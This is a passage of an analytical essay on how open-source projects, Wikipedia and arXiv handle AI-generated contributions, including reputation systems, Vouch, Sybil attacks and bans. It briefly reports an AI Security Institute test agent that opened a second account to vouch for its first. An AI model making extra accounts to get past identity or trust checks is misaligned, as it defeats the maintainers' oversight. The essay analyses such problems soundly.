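Those two findings are consistent because most edits were good to begin with. Suppose a wiki receives 90 good edits and 10 bad ones a week, and requiring an account deters 20% of the good edits and 60% of the bad. The requirement prevents 6 bad edits but also 18 good ones. If AI text changed the mix to 30 good edits and 70 bad, the same requirement would prevent 42 bad edits and only 6 good ones. A barrier that did more harm than good in 2015 might therefore be worth having now.

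This assumes that the barrier still deters the same shares, which is doubtful. An agent can register an account in seconds, as one did twice in the AI Security Institute's test, while registering is still just as tedious for a reader who has noticed a typo.

Hill and Shaw's causal claim is stronger than one based on comparing open and closed wikis, because it relies on a sudden change in many wikis. Its weak point is that a wiki may have started requiring accounts during a burst of vandalism, when bad edits would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The study would then overstate how many bad edits the rule stopped, but this bias wouldn't explain the loss of good edits.

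### Projects closed to outside code

A growing number of software projects have gone further and refuse outsiders' code. tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, was an early example. In January 2026, its founder explained in *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) that the project would start automatically closing outside pull requests because of an influx of poor AI-generated ones. Ruiz writes code with AI and already accepted AI-written code, so a ban on AI would not have addressed his concern. He expected to have to defend the decision, but most responses were favorable. tldraw's *Contributing* page now asks people to report bugs and suggest features, and to link to their own copy of the code if an example would help.

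Shigeoka (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, lists other projects that narrowed or closed this route in the first half of the year. Ladybird, an independent web browser, stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* says that the note-taking program accepts pull requests only from long-term contributors who know the code, and closes the rest without review. Someone who had contributed for a year replied to ask whether they could continue. A fixed threshold, such as Godot's three merged pull requests, would have made that clear.

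Projects that refuse outside code can still use what outsiders know. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes Flue, a framework for building AI agents, whose maintainers close every outside pull request and turn it into an issue or a discussion. They then decide what to build, and often build it with their own agents. When a model can write the fix, a clear description of the problem may be more useful to a maintainer than a stranger's code. Maintainers also know what instructions their own agents received, which they can't know for a stranger's agent.

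Taylor Otwell, who created the web framework Laravel, drew the opposite conclusion. He turned off issues on most of the project's smaller packages and told people who find a bug to have a coding agent write a pull request. According to *Taylor disabled GitHub Issues on most Laravel open-source packages* (Barnes, 2026), Otwell doesn't mind if the code is poor, because it documents the problem and somebody can improve it later. Barnes notes that the maintainers of other PHP projects accept only issues and write the fixes themselves. Both approaches leave maintainers with one stream of contributions instead of two, but Laravel's is harder for users who can't judge what the agent has written.

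GitHub's controls couldn't have solved Jazzband's problem, because they restrict people who lack the right to change the code, and every Jazzband member had that right. Chiang reports that Jazzband's closing announcement linked open membership to whether the group could operate safely. Jazzband could have put new members on probation, but it would have needed people to review their contributions and decide on promotions, work that open membership had largely avoided.

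Chiang's main objection to all these limits is that people mistake them for security. The backdoor found in 2024 in xz, a widely used compression tool, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages the following year, both reached users in releases from accounts that projects already trusted. A limit on newcomers would not have stopped those releases. It can stop a crude attack by a stranger, and it may give maintainers time to look more carefully at what insiders do, if they use it that way.

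Projects can also reduce the load without excluding anyone. No person at curl looks at a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated test jobs, and Chiang reports that pull requests haven't been a problem for the project. Test suites can't check security reports this way, so curl relied on ending payments for them, though anyone can still report a vulnerability without being paid. The payment programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since 2019.

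### One-time contributors before the limits

People often cite *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* for the harm to newcomers. The study covers 294 popular projects from a directory of projects that advertise tasks suitable for beginners. It used a statistical model to estimate the normal level and variation of each measure from weekly data for 2023 and 2024, projected them into 2025, and compared the projection with what happened.

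| Pull requests in 2025, compared with the projection | Number per week | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 6.8% higher | 1.1% lower |
| People who contributed more than once | 6.9% higher | 3.5% lower |
| One-time contributors | 5.8% higher | 18.2% lower |

The last figure is a relative change. In absolute terms, the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was about nine percentage points below the projection, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 41%.

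Across all the projects, there were about 520 more pull requests a week than the model projected. Only about 25 of these came from one-time contributors, or one per project every twelve weeks. Nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed to the same project at least twice, a group that includes both regular developers and strangers who send pull requests in batches. A cap would limit the batches, but shutting out one-time contributors would have removed very little of the extra volume in 2025. That may have changed since, as flagged slop rose steeply in 2026.

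The study can't establish that AI caused the drop in merges. AI reached all the projects, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and the effects of anything else that changed in 2025 can't be separated from those of AI. The researchers tested their method by pretending that the change had happened in January 2024. The test correctly showed no effect on the overall pull request figures, but it showed false effects for issues, which suggests that issues were already changing. The researchers ran this test only on the totals, so they didn't test the 18% figure for one-time contributors, which was the largest effect on merging.

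The data also end in December 2025, before GitHub introduced any of its new controls, and the sample leaves out projects that had disabled pull requests or issues. The study therefore describes the conditions that led to the limits but can't show their effects.

### Who becomes the next maintainer

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* nevertheless warns that turning newcomers away will hurt projects later. Maintainers usually start as newcomers and take years to become regulars. A project that excludes newcomers will look healthy for a while, because its current maintainers are still there and have less to read. By the time they leave, nobody will have learned to replace them. In the study's survey of 229 people who work on open-source software, about 71% said they were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reading them, while only 34% were likely to divide the sorting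 among more people. Projects seem to prefer the measures that need the least extra work, and those tend to shut people out.

Lamb used to give newcomers priority because DataFusion needed more code and because teaching them was an investment in the community. Now the project gets far more code than it can review, and when he comments on a pull request, he often receives what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He doubts that the contributor learns anything. Long-standing contributors wait weeks for him, though he partly blames his own habit of starting too many things at once.

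Lamb now plans to give priority to people who use the software. They know which changes would be useful and have a reason to keep working until the code is right. He also favors earlier contributors, pull requests that someone else has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers but is confident that motivated ones will find a way.

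His plan only changes the order of the queue, so when more work arrives than anyone can review, the submissions at the back are never reviewed. If a project can review 40 pull requests a week and the favored groups send 38, all the other newcomers compete for the remaining two reviews. Still, putting users first is kinder to newcomers than requiring a track record, because someone can show on their first day that they depend on the software and have hit a real problem.

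Other maintainers agree with Lamb about the lost teaching. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports on a discussion among fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. The organisers expected complaints about review time, but the group kept returning to the loss of contact with people. Mentoring contributors is what many of them enjoy about the work. One had suspected that a contributor was an agent, then discovered that a person had written the text the night before. The group was small, and maintainers who are unhappy about AI may have been more likely to join, but the discussion suggests that newcomers can lose mentoring even without a formal limit if reviewers lose interest in teaching.

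Who is right in this disagreement depends on whom the limits deter. Suppose 100 newcomers a year each send one pull request, each review takes an hour, and five of the newcomers become regulars. The project spends 20 hours of review for each regular it gains. If AI raises the number of newcomers to 400 but the same five stay, that figure rises to 80 hours, which illustrates Lamb's complaint. Now suppose a limit brings the number of newcomers back down to 100. If four of the five future regulars remain, the project spends 25 hours on each and the limit has worked well. If only one remains, the project spends 100 hours to gain one regular and has lost the other four.

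Limits on newcomers may turn away people collecting merged code for a CV, who can go elsewhere, while people who care about a project will probably accept a small first task or a cap of two pull requests. But limits may also turn away future maintainers, few of whom know at the start that they will stay. Many of them presumably arrive with one bug to fix, and a project that won't accept the fix gives them no reason to come back. Godot's rule and GitHub's caps allow that first fix, but Joplin's pause and tldraw's policy don't.

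GitHub's records could help answer the question, because projects have switched on the caps at different times. Researchers could compare newcomers who arrived shortly before and after each project's cap took effect, and count how many were still contributing a year later. Projects that adopt a cap because they are in trouble would distort the result. Organisation-wide caps would be more informative, since they also cover projects that had no flood of submissions. The first of those caps date from August 2026, so a full year of data won't exist before late 2027.

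## Reputation and vouching

When GitHub exempts people from a cap because a project has merged their earlier pull requests, it relies on their reputation. A reputation is a summary of someone's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat them now.

Suppose a cardiologist starts editing Wikipedia. Her name is her identity. Her medical licence is a credential, because an outside body certifies something about her. If an experienced editor tells the others that she is trustworthy, that editor is vouching for her. She has no reputation on Wikipedia until she has edited. An anonymous account with thousands of good edits has a reputation but none of the other three.

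Maintainers often judge reputation without calculating anything. In 82 of the slop cases that Raskin and colleagues studied, they cited the author's profile, noting for example that a new account had opened several pull requests in a short time. Experience seems to matter for AI-written code. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) compared pull requests that coding agents had written for more and less experienced developers. The less experienced group had a 31% lower acceptance rate, and their merged pull requests took about five times as long to be merged. Even for documentation, projects accepted 75% of their pull requests, compared with 93% for the more experienced group. Experienced people may be better at directing an agent, but maintainers may also be quicker to accept work from people they know.

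Reviewers say they care more about how a newcomer behaves during review than about the newcomer's profile. In the survey of 239 reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 82% said a good response to feedback would make a newcomer's AI-authored pull request more credible, and 23% said the same of an active profile.

### Votes

Under Stack Exchange's long-standing rules, an author gains 10 points when someone votes an answer up and 15 when the asker accepts it, and loses 2 when someone votes it down. Points unlock privileges. On Stack Overflow, members have traditionally needed 15 points to vote posts up, 125 to vote them down, 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review and 3,000 to vote to close questions.

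These values encourage people to answer, because a mistake loses them few points. An answer that gets four downvotes for every upvote still earns its author points. If a member with 10,000 points started posting bad answers, it would take 5,000 downvotes to remove all their points. Points therefore measure how much popular work someone has done, and are a poor measure of their error rate. An answer to a common beginner question can also earn far more points than the solution to a hard problem that only a dozen people will ever read.

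Voters often can't test an answer before voting, so a plausible but wrong answer may get many votes. They can also vote for their friends, or for themselves from a second account.

### Work that survives

In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) proposed basing authors' reputations on what later editors do with their work, without using ratings. Authors gain points when others keep their work and lose points when others quickly undo it. An editor who wants to damage a rival's reputation has to undo the rival's work and risks losing points if someone else restores it.

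Everyone starts with 0.1 points, and the maximum is 22,026. Each time someone revises an article, the system checks how much text from other authors' last ten versions is still there. If an author added *n* words and a share *s* of them survives, the author gains

7.85 × *s* × *n*^0.6 × ln(1 + *R*),

where *R* is the reputation of the person making the revision. Suppose an author adds 100 words and the next editor keeps 80. If that editor has 1,000 points, the author gains about 690. If the editor is new, the author gains about 9. The logarithm keeps the most established editors from drowning out everyone else.

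Moving a paragraph or removing vandalism adds no new text, so a second rule covers edits in general. It compares the article before the edit, just after it, and after each of the next three revisions. Writing *d* for the amount of change between two versions, it starts from

(*d*(before, later) − *d*(after, later)) / *d*(before, after).

An edit's score is 1 if later editors kept it and −1 if they undid it completely. The full rule is lenient toward edits that are only slightly unhelpful, but multiplies losses by about 19. Together, these adjustments mean that an author loses about five times as many points when an editor completely undoes a contribution as they would have gained if that editor had kept it. An author whose paragraph is rewritten still gains some points, because the distance formula counts a replaced word as half a change.

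Adler and de Alfaro applied the rules to the full histories of the French and Italian Wikipedias. They calculated each author's reputation at the time of each edit, then checked whether the edit lasted. They called an edit short-lived if the next few revisions undid nearly all of it. Excluding people without accounts, 5.7% of French edits, measured in words, were short-lived, compared with 23.9% for low-reputation authors. They also tested a simpler measure of reputation, the number of edits a person had made.

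| Wikipedia and type of reputation | Low-reputation authors' edits that were short-lived | Short-lived edits that came from low-reputation authors |
|---|---|---|
| French, surviving work | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| French, edit count | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| Italian, surviving work | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Italian, edit count | 11.5% | 19.1% |

The French figures imply that low-reputation authors made about 8% of the edits. A reviewer who read only those edits would have seen nearly a third of the short-lived ones, about four times as many as in a random sample of the same size. But authors in good standing made the rest of the short-lived edits, and about three quarters of the low-reputation authors' edits were not short-lived. Many of the low-reputation authors were good newcomers. Because new accounts are free, the system has to start newcomers near the bottom of the reputation scale, as Friedman and Resnick's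 model would predict.

Editors also undo good work, for example in articles about current events, which change constantly. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia and judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad. They judged only 16% of other authors' short-lived edits to be bad and 68% to be good. Low reputation is therefore a better warning of bad work than the main results suggest, but the heavy penalty for undone edits would often fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

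Counting edits worked almost as well as the elaborate formula. Adler and de Alfaro suspected this was because nobody had been trying to raise their count, and expected people to automate needless edits if the count became the official measure. Surviving work is harder to fake, but survival shows only that later editors left something alone. A fluent paragraph with an invented fact might outlast a clumsy one that is true, and the French data end in July 2006, long before anyone could produce thousands of such paragraphs.

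### From disclosure to vouching at Ghostty

Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a program in which people type commands to their computer. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI daily and lets contributors use it, but in 2025 he began requiring them to disclose it. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that he used to get perhaps one bad pull request every six months, and by then was getting one every other week. That was still a small number, but he lost patience. He liked to coach inexperienced contributors, and saw no reason to make the effort "if it's just an AI on the other side". One contributor left after harsh feedback that Hashimoto thinks he wouldn't have given ten years earlier.

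Within weeks, about half of Ghostty's pull requests included a disclosure. Even if some contributors didn't disclose their AI use, this was a much better response than the kernel's tag got, perhaps because Ghostty is a smaller project with one person visibly in charge. But disclosure only helped Hashimoto decide how to read a pull request after it had arrived.

Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* went further. Contributors had to name the tool and the extent of its use, and be able to explain their changes without AI help. A maintainer could still find out whether they understood the code only by starting a review. In February 2026 Hashimoto released Vouch, software that moves the first decision to before the pull request. At Ghostty it works like this:

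1. A newcomer opens a discussion and explains briefly what they want to change and why. They must write it themselves, without AI.
2. If a maintainer approves, they reply "!vouch", and the newcomer's username goes into a public text file.
3. When anyone opens a pull request, a program looks for their name in the file and closes the pull request if it isn't there. Bots and people who already have the right to change the code can skip this check.
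4. If someone repeatedly breaks the rules or submits poor work, a maintainer can denounce them. The file then shows a minus sign before their name, sometimes with a reason, and bots close whatever they open in the project.
5. Other projects can set their own copies of Vouch to read Ghostty's list and apply its decisions.

People who had contributed to Ghostty before the change had to ask for a vouch like everyone else. A project that had kept a record of merged work could have exempted them.

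Getting vouched for is meant to be easy. The software's FAQ compares it to introducing yourself in any normal social setting (quoted in Rudra, 2026, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). A vouched contributor may submit code, but maintainers still review it. Hashimoto let projects set other rules, writing in the announcement, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). A project could, for example, admit everyone except people on the denounced list.

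In everyday life, people who vouch for a stranger risk their own reputation. The Vouch tool has no penalty for a bad choice, and its list has no field for who vouched for each person. This matters less when only maintainers can vouch, since they will have to deal with the newcomer's code. It could matter more now that projects can name other people who may vouch, a change Hashimoto announced under the username mitchellh.

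Reading an introduction takes much less time than reading code. If an introduction takes two minutes and a bad pull request takes twenty, the system saves reviewers time when it keeps out bad code from more than one in ten newcomers. The burden on honest people falls mostly on those who contribute only once. A regular contributor needs one vouch for years of work, but someone fixing a single typo also needs one and may decide not to bother. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites earlier research by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the code changes.

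Nobody seems to have published results for Vouch, whose documentation called it experimental at release. Vouch's GitHub page had over 3,000 stars within two weeks, which shows interest but not success. Ghostty could learn much about whether Vouch works by counting how many people asked for a vouch, how many it refused, how many vouched contributors it later denounced, and how many people never came back after a bot closed their pull request. In April 2026, Hashimoto announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that the project would move elsewhere. According to Linuxiac's *Ghostty Developer Loses Confidence in GitHub’s Reliability*, the reason was GitHub's outages, so the move isn't evidence for or against Vouch.

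### One person with many accounts

Every kind of reputation is vulnerable to someone who opens many accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. In his model, computers have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. A computer can verify that two identities belong to different machines only by setting a task that one machine couldn't manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

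"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) proves that using computing puzzles to check that each identity belongs to a separate machine doesn't work well. A machine with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten machines. If the tests take place at different times, a single machine can pass as any number, because it can finish one puzzle before starting the next. Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If a system accepts anyone whom three accepted identities vouch for, three dishonest machines can bring in as many fake identities as they like.

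Hashimoto's design avoids this last problem within a single project, because admitted newcomers can't admit others. The AI Security Institute's agent, which opened a second account to vouch for its first, would have gained nothing by doing this at Ghostty. But one person can still ask for a vouch under two names. That used to require inventing two believable people, but a model can now write both introductions in seconds. The rule against AI-written requests is as hard to enforce as any other ban on AI text.

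Adler and de Alfaro's original formula is also easy to cheat. Someone could add 100 harmless words to an obscure article, then use a second new account to make a small edit that leaves those words in place. This earns more than 9 points, and an author stops counting as low-reputation at about 6.4. *Robust content-driven reputation* (2008) describes a version that prevents this. A group of accounts can't raise its highest reputation without doing useful work, which means moving articles in a direction that high-reputation editors agree with. Splitting a contribution among several accounts doesn't earn extra reputation either. The paper argues that edits requiring no effort, such as adding random text, are never useful. That was a safe assumption in 2008, but a language model can now correct grammar in hundreds of articles with very little effort from the attacker. Wikipedia would still benefit,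 because the attacker would have to improve the articles to gain reputation.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. Someone has to check, usually by hand or in person, that each person gets only one identity, which is expensive. They also have to find and cancel stolen identities. Open projects have mostly been unwilling to require such a check from someone who wants to fix a bug.

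### When a trusted account goes bad

The xz backdoor came from an account with a good reputation. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the compression project for more than two years. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed its tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, published two releases with a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer at Microsoft found it by chance after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

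No summary of past conduct could have given a warning, because the conduct had been good. If earning trust takes *n* sound contributions, each requiring effort *c*, and abusing it is worth *G*, an attacker gains whenever *G* is greater than *nc*. For a backdoor in software that much of the internet uses, *G* is enormous, and AI has made *c* smaller. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* concludes that projects lack review capacity and proper management of permissions. A project could require a second person to approve every release, even when it knows the first person well. This could still fail if the second approver were another of the attacker's accounts.

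An attacker who doesn't want to spend time building a reputation can steal one. The Shai-Hulud worm stole software publishers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of their packages under their names. Because reputation belongs to an account, a better reputation makes the account a more attractive target. Vouch would not stop this, since a thief who controls a maintainer's account passes the check automatically. The project needs a way to detect unusual account activity and suspend the account's rights without blaming the owner.

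Both attacks are rare. A maintainer is much more likely to meet a good contributor who gets busy, starts using an agent, and stops reading what it writes. How soon the contributor's reputation falls depends on how the system calculates it. On Stack Exchange it would hardly move. Adler and de Alfaro's formula reacts almost too strongly. Say three editors, each with 1,000 points, revise an article in turn. If the first removes a contributor's 100-word addition and the other two leave it out, the contributor loses about 33,000 points, which is more than anyone can have. At Ghostty, nothing happens until a maintainer notices and acts.

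*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that reputation has become a weaker guide because a well-known contributor may have left most of a change to AI, while a newcomer may have carefully checked what an agent wrote. It recommends asking for evidence with each contribution, and more evidence when a mistake would do more damage. This seems right for security-sensitive code, but for small changes the extra paperwork could easily take longer than the review that a good reputation was supposed to save.

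### Shared lists and appeals

Shared lists are one way to build the cross-project reputation that *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* suggests. They spare honest people from repeating probation at every project, so someone who works on ten related projects could introduce themselves once.

But sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose 50 projects accept each other's vouches, and each has a 2% chance of being fooled by a particular impostor. An impostor who tries them all has a 64% chance of fooling at least one, and then gets into all 50. Suppose also that a contributor works on ten projects, each with a 0.5% chance of wrongly denouncing them. Without sharing, one wrongful denouncement shuts them out of one project. With sharing, they have nearly a 5% chance of being shut out of all ten, and the denouncement might have started with an argument unrelated to code.

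Denouncement is also harder on a programmer who uses their real name at work than on a spammer, who can drop the account and open another. A project that already requires vouching could keep most bad contributors out by removing them from the list of vouched contributors. Publicly denouncing them mainly adds embarrassment, blocks their bug reports, and passes the judgement on to other projects.

People have already begun combining the lists. Later in February, rosslazer's *Show HN* presented a site that collects every public Vouch file it can find on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. But a vouch may mean that someone wrote a polite introduction at one project and that they have contributed for five years at another, so the combined score has no defined meaning.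 The weighting would also make a popular project's mistake count for more than a small project's.

Neither Vouch's documentation nor Ghostty's contribution rules describe an appeal process. A maintainer can reverse a decision by editing one line of a text file, but may never see a request to do so, because bots close whatever a denounced person opens in the project. Someone denounced by mistake would have to reach a maintainer some other way, and then ask every project that had copied the entry to remove it. Some projects do let people try again. Raskin and colleagues quote a bot at Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, that invites people to resubmit if they think it closed their pull request in error.

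Adler and de Alfaro's system has a kind of built-in appeal, because any editor can restore work that someone else removed, and its author then regains the points. With a list, people have to handle appeals themselves. Projects that share lists could require a written reason and a link to the evidence for each denouncement, and treat a denouncement from another project as a reason to look more closely instead of blocking the contributor automatically. Sharing would then save less time, mostly in cases where a mistake would hurt someone.

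## Strikes, bans and the removal of past work

If a contributor keeps submitting poor work, Ghostty's maintainers can block them permanently. Other institutions have milder options, such as warnings, temporary suspensions and strikes (recorded violations that bring a penalty or count towards one). Some also delete the contributor's earlier work.

A penalty can deter people from submitting unchecked work, keep out those who already have, or repair the damage, but few penalties do all three. A year's ban may deter other authors and stops the banned one from submitting, but it leaves their earlier papers online. Deleting an editor's old articles repairs the encyclopedia but does nothing to stop other careless editors.

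### When a penalty deters

Suppose a researcher has asked a model for 50 references, and checking them would take three hours. Skipping the check saves that time but risks a penalty. If *s* is the time saved, *L* is the loss from the penalty measured in the same units, and *p* is the chance of suffering it, the penalty deters when

*pL* > *s*.

If a one-year ban would be as bad for this researcher as losing 300 hours of work, the ban deters them as long as *p* is above 1%.

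The researcher suffers the penalty only if the list contains an invented reference, someone notices it, and the institution acts. If the chances are 30%, 20% and 25%, *p* is 1.5% and the expected loss is 4.5 hours, so checking is worthwhile. If the institution acts in only 10% of cases, the expected loss falls to 1.8 hours and checking is no longer worthwhile.

The 20% is loosely based on an estimate for arXiv. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers from four large collections. They estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The rest were in papers that moderators rejected, presumably often for other reasons, so the chance that anyone noticed a non-existent reference was probably lower than 21.2%.

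Institutions can also reduce the temptation to skip checking references. If software could check the researcher's list in three minutes, a one in 6,000 chance of a ban would be enough to deter them from skipping it. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) asks why arXiv doesn't build citations as links that give an error when the cited paper doesn't exist. That would eliminate most invented references without punishing anyone. It wouldn't catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

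The rule also depends on people knowing that they are taking a risk. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, told Nature that researchers trust model output too much. Authors who believe their references are real aren't weighing three hours against a ban. Publicity about the penalty might still help by making them aware that models invent references.

*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, gives a reason for starting with small penalties. Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. These communities typically punished a first offence lightly and increased the penalty for repeated or serious ones. Most people followed the rules willingly as long as they believed that others did too. A small fine reminded the offender that someone was watching and reassured everyone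 else. A heavy fine could make a person who had broken a rule only once resent and oppose the whole arrangement.

Her argument depends on people staying around and being able to watch each other, and an irrigator can't come back under a new identity.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv chose a severe penalty for a first offence. Dietterich (2026) announced it on 14 May in a thread on X. If a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check a model's output, they receive a one-year ban. Examples include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make changes, and a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich's reasoning is that if the authors missed these things, arXiv can't trust anything else in the paper.

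arXiv already held authors responsible for everything in their papers and had penalised violations, but it had no standard sanction for this one. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and that readers can file complaints about papers already online. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the moderators' finding before the ban takes effect, and authors can appeal.

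Accounts of what happens after the year differ. Dietterich wrote that a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's later papers before arXiv will take them, and gave no end date. The blog Economist Writing Every Day called this a lifetime ban from using arXiv for preprints, since the purpose of a preprint is to circulate work before review. In July, Sigurðsson described milder terms, under which authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. He said that after three such papers, authors typically face no further restrictions. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that arXiv made the May clarification on X and not on a formal page of its site, which may be why people read the terms so differently.

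In Sigurðsson's version, authors are banned for a year, and some then serve a probation that ends once they have three accepted papers. At the usual pace of journals, an author who writes one paper at a time might need another year and a half to complete the probation. Someone who keeps publishing in journals during the ban could presumably have three accepted papers ready when it ends.

Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising the sanctions as a deterrent. Economist Writing Every Day quotes a post in which Sigurðsson wrote that the extra consequences were largely meant to "throttle" people who repeatedly send in terrible papers. The ban could limit these people's submissions even if it deterred nobody.

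### What arXiv treats as proof

Leftover chatbot text is nearly conclusive evidence, but a reference that a moderator can't find needs more care. Zhao and colleagues' software failed to match 1.54% of references after two rounds of automatic searching and cleaning, before they turned to Google Scholar. They estimated that invented references made up only 0.39% of those on arXiv in August 2025, so most of the references unmatched at that stage were probably real works that the databases lacked or the software had misread. An author wrongly accused of inventing a reference can easily respond by producing the cited paper.

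Google Scholar is also becoming less reliable for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that it lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but that seem not to exist. An author could copy such a reference without using a model, and arXiv's rule covers only unchecked AI output.

A strict standard of evidence also doesn't guarantee fair enforcement, because arXiv has to decide which papers to examine. Suppose two groups of authors invent references equally often, but the detection algorithm flags one group's papers twice as often. That group will receive about twice as many bans, even if every banned author did invent references. When someone predicted on X that arXiv would punish people without connections and spare famous ones, Dietterich agreed that both the algorithm and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study the question.

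### Everyone whose name is on the paper

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. This can be harsh on people who work with many others. If a researcher puts their name on 20 papers a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing a reference that a colleague's model invented, they have an 18% chance of at least one such paper in a year. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, objects in Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, that papers in the field pass back and forth between co-authors several times, and that arXiv in effect expects every author to check every citation.

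But joint responsibility gives each author a reason to make sure somebody has checked. Zhao and colleagues found that papers by single authors and small teams had much higher rates of invented references than papers by larger teams. This might be because larger teams have more people to check the references, although they may also have more experience or use models differently.

The rule needs exceptions because anyone can add a famous name to a paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that co-authors share responsibility only if they agreed to be listed. If someone added a name without permission, arXiv would generally report the person who added it to that person's institution. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands of physicists, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted it without clearance, though arXiv may also suspend that person. One person replying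 to Dietterich suggested sending each listed author a confirmation email, which would settle many of these cases in advance.

### Has the ban changed anything?

arXiv doesn't seem to have published the number of authors it has banned. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising an October report in Nature, states only that it banned a group of authors in May over invented references.

arXiv could face many cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over their study period, which ended in August 2025. If 3.6% of the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026 contained invented references, that would be nearly 1,500 cases in a month. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity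 at Northwestern University, said that judging every case and every appeal would be onerous, but that authors would have little reason to change if arXiv punished only a few.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the September total, which was a record. Submissions had run at about 30,000 a month from March to July. On 1 October arXiv limited every author to two papers a month. The ban clearly hadn't solved the problem of volume, but it wasn't designed to, since an author can submit any number of papers with real references. These totals therefore don't show whether the ban deterred carelessness.

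None of these accounts measures deterrence. Researchers could measure it by repeating Zhao and colleagues' analysis for the months before and after May 2026 and comparing arXiv with preprint servers that did not announce a ban. A larger fall in invented references on arXiv would suggest that the penalty worked. Part of the difference might come from banned authors moving to the other servers, as Natalie Khalil, founder of an AI peer-review company, predicted they would, but researchers could correct for this by following individual authors.

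They could also find out whether a few people cause most of the trouble, since exclusion would then be more effective. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told Nature that informal evidence suggests a small number of people produce much of the slop. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few people are to blame, because invented references were spread thinly over many papers. But they counted papers, and a small group of prolific authors could still have written many of those with only a few invented references. Raskin and colleagues found that the typical author of a flagged pull request on GitHub had only one flagged, so exclusion would have achieved less there.

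### Deleting an editor's past work unread

arXiv's announced penalty applies to an author's future papers. Wikipedia's editors can also remove what someone has already written, without reading it. They call this presumptive removal, and it is much broader than criterion G15, which requires evidence of unchecked AI text on the page itself. Wikipedia already had a similar procedure for people who repeatedly copied text from elsewhere.

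Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline applies once editors have determined that someone has a history of using AI. At least one of the following must also be true:

- An administrator has blocked the person for using AI, even if only from part of the site.
- The person is inactive, meaning that they have made no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days.
- They have disclosed their AI use and agreed to a clean-up.
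- Editors have agreed on removal at a noticeboard, a page where they discuss problems with particular users.

If the person is blocked, editors must give them time to appeal, usually about a week, before removing their edits, and can't remove any while an appeal or discussion is under way. The removed edits must also match the person's likely AI edits in timing and pattern, so editors need to work out when the person started using AI. Edits from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are very unlikely to qualify.

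Editors can then undo the person's changes to existing articles. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, an editor can put a deletion notice on it. If no one removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold and deletes the page. Editors can propose the same article more than once, which Wikipedia's ordinary version of the procedure doesn't allow.

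Anyone may restore the removed text, but they then take responsibility for it and must review all of it, along with its sources, and rewrite whatever breaks Wikipedia's rules. Someone who wants a deleted article back can ask for it on the same terms. Editors who repeatedly restore bad material are likely to face sanctions themselves.

Suppose a blocked editor made 200 edits with AI, and each takes 15 minutes to check and one minute to undo. Removing them all without checking saves volunteers about 47 hours. If half the edits are faulty, the project also loses 100 sound ones, so removal makes sense if a typical sound edit is worth less than 28 minutes of a volunteer's time. That threshold falls to about 16 minutes if only 10% are faulty and rises to 140 if 90% are. Checking would also miss some faults, which somewhat strengthens the case for removal.

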